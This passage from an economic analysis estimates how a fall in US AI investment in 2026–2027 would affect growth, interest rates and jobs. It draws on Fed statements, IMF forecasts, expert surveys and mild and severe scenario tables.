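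But AI probably explains only part of the decline. Manufacturers also faced tariffs, as Myers West notes, and expensive oil helped keep inflation and interest rates high. Companies that don't need more offices won't build them just because more electricians are available. Construction of power facilities grew by 6%, probably in part to supply data centres, so some investment outside data centres would fall if data-centre construction did.

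Timing is another problem. Cancelling a data centre frees its builders at once, but they cannot start on a hospital or a block of flats until somebody has planned and financed it. Crowding out is therefore a better reason to expect a recovery after a bust than to expect the economy to avoid a bad first year.

### The Fed's position in late 2026

Duprey (2026) reports in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat* that in late November 2026 the Fed's benchmark rate was 3.75–4% and investors widely expected a quarter-point increase on 9 December. Inflation was about 3.5%, against a target of 2%. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, blamed tariffs, geopolitical conflict and growing demand connected with AI investment. He thought the effect of existing tariffs had largely passed but that faster AI investment could push prices up further, especially for semiconductors.

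If Williams is right, a bust would remove one of the causes of inflation, making it easier for the Fed to support the economy. The Fed could start by cancelling planned rate increases. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, also seems open to lower rates in the long run. According to 凤凰网, he thinks AI will eventually let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation.

Energy prices could still make the Fed hesitate. The IMF does not expect US inflation excluding food and energy to return to 2% until mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). The news in early December that employers had cut 6,000 jobs weakened the case for raising rates, but it did not ease the pressure on prices.

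The Fed also has less room to cut interest rates than it had in 2001, when it lowered its rate by 4.75 points in a year. Starting from 3.75–4%, it could cut by less than four points before reaching zero. That is plenty for the half-point loss of growth in Furman's simulation, but it leaves less margin for a severe bust.

Rate cuts take time to work, too. In Furman's simulation, the Fed moves gradually. If, for example, it closed 15% of the gap between its current rate and the rate it wanted each quarter, a one-point cut would be only about half complete after a year. Builders would then need months to respond to cheaper mortgages by building more houses. In 2001 the Fed cut rates much faster, and the economy still went into recession.

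The biggest problem would be that lenders no longer want to lend. CoreWeave's debt already yields more than 15%, so even if a one-point rate cut were passed on in full, the company would still pay more than 14%. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reports the IMF's warning that debt and concentrated holdings could worsen a fall in AI shares. In a bad enough case, lenders would cut back on credit and the economy would suffer seriously. The IMF added that governments and central banks had limited room to help.

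The Fed might set off the bust itself. Higher borrowing costs would hurt the AI companies that depend on loans. The IMF (2025) notes that the Fed was raising rates between June 1999 and May 2000, as the dot-com boom peaked. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the Fed should not raise rates in response to every price rise from the build-out, because the new capacity should eventually lower costs. That may be right over ten years, but the Fed can't easily wait that long with inflation at 3.5%.

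### How many jobs depend on the boom

In Furman's simulation, the build-out and the share gains together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly 500,000 people. Reversing that effect would raise the rate from 4.0% to about 4.3%. By comparison, employers cut about 2.4 million jobs after the dot-com boom.

Brown's point is about technology companies, but other workers and businesses are also at risk. Builders and electricians are in more danger than programmers, because their work ends when construction stops. Restaurants and shops would also lose customers if shareholders spent less, though these losses would be spread across the country and harder to trace to AI.

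Successful AI could put far more people out of work. Caldwell cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 and 2027 may need to generate $1 trillion of yearly revenue. If customers paid for that by cutting jobs that cost $100,000 each, they would cut ten million. Half of those, equal to 3% of all US jobs, might be in the United States.

This is an extreme assumption, since some customers will use AI to sell more rather than to employ fewer people. Caldwell replies that these customers would then take business from competitors with more staff, who would have to lay people off, though workers should eventually find new jobs. Caldwell expects interest rates to fall whether AI succeeds or fails, but people could lose their jobs in either case.

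### What economists answered in surveys

Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (30 October 2026) reports answers to two questions from a panel of finance experts run by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. As the magazine summarises them, the questions were whether the amount of money riding on AI puts the broader economy at risk, and whether the way money flows within the industry makes that risk worse. The article quotes three experts on each question.

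On the first question, Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed, because hyperscalers dominate the stock market and have taken on more debt, and suppliers fund their own customers. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth also agreed but thought the expected benefits made the risk well worth taking. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed. He compared AI to the internet in 1999 and thought wars and financial crises, which hit many industries at once, were more dangerous than a bet on one technology.

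The experts disagreed more about circular deals, in which AI companies finance their own customers. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought these made the system more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. He recalled that Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers in 1999 but noted that Nvidia's lending is small compared with its cash flow. Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that the deals don't add to the risk because they keep losses inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds.

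Parker is right about money that comes from a chip supplier. But Vamvakidis and Wu describe 14 circular deals since 2023 that combined about $300 billion of equity with $650 billion of debt, in return for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a customer in one of these deals failed, its suppliers would lose revenue and the debt would lose value. Pension funds, insurers and banks also hold AI debt, so the industry can't absorb all the losses.

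Surveys like this measure whether experts agree with a statement, but their reasons are often more informative. Kaplan and Mester, for example, gave the same answer with very different levels of concern. Neither answer includes a probability of a bust or an estimate of the damage, and six quoted experts can't show what most economists think.

In the Wall Street Journal's October 2026 survey, the median forecaster saw a 24% chance of a recession in the next 12 months. Caldwell considers this low for the survey, similar to the calm years of the later 2010s, and suspects that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate the risk. The 24% figure is still above the historical average. The United States has had 11 recessions since 1950, so one has begun in about 14% of years.

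The 24% covers recessions from any cause, including oil prices and higher interest rates, so the chance of one caused by AI must be lower. The forecasters also answered before the worst of the November sell-off. The 12 months they were forecasting end in October 2027, before the year in which Redwood expects AI investment to fall, so someone who agreed completely with Redwood about the bust could still have given the Journal a low probability.

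### A mild bust and a severe one

Combining the estimates shows roughly how bad a bust would have to be to cause a recession. Suppose US growth would otherwise be 2.3%, as the IMF forecasts for 2027, and that rising AI investment contributes 0.3 percentage points of that, after subtracting imports. Suppose also that GDP is $32 trillion, that AI investment is $581 billion, of which 60% is spent on imports, and that households cut their yearly spending within the year by 1.5 cents for each dollar they lose on shares.

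In the mild case, AI investment falls by 10% and households lose $10 trillion, about a sixth of the value of their shares. In the severe case, AI investment falls by half and households lose $20 trillion. Rate cuts recover a third of the lost growth in the mild case but a quarter in the severe one, because lenders are more cautious.

| Percentage points of growth | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
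| Growth without a bust | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| AI investment stops rising | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| AI investment falls | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Households spend less | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Growth before rate cuts | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Help from rate cuts | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Growth after rate cuts | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The mild case is a disappointing year without a recession, much as Capital Economics expects. Bivens also considers a $10 trillion loss in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, a presentation for the Economic Policy Institute, but assumes that households cut spending by 2 cents per dollar lost. The resulting loss is about 0.65% of GDP, so the result doesn't change much.

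The severe case looks like 2001, when GDP grew by 1.0% even though the economy spent eight months in recession, so 1.1% growth would not be reassuring. The estimate of how much rate cuts would help is the least certain number in the table. Furman earlier guessed that other sectors might have made up half of AI's contribution if the boom had never happened. That guess is of little use here, because an economy without the boom would have had no sudden loss to absorb.

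Changing one assumption at a time in the severe case shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the severe case | Growth before rate cuts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI investment disappears completely | 0.3% |
| Households cut spending by 2.7 cents per dollar lost | About zero |
| Other private investment also falls by 5% | −0.1% |
| Nobody subtracts imports | −0.3% |

Jefferies' 44% figure leaves out imports, which turns weak growth into a contraction. Much of the alarm over the figure comes from this omission.

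The stronger argument for Jefferies' warning is that other investment could fall too. The rest of private investment is 16.1% of GDP, almost nine times as large as AI investment, so a 5% drop in it would do more harm than losing all the AI investment left after the severe case's first halving. Redwood, Caldwell and Furman all expect the rest of the economy to keep its access to credit, probably more cheaply. Wood's comparison with 2008 implies the opposite. If losses on AI loans made banks and funds refuse to lend to home builders and manufacturers, other investment would fall just when the Fed was counting on it to rise.
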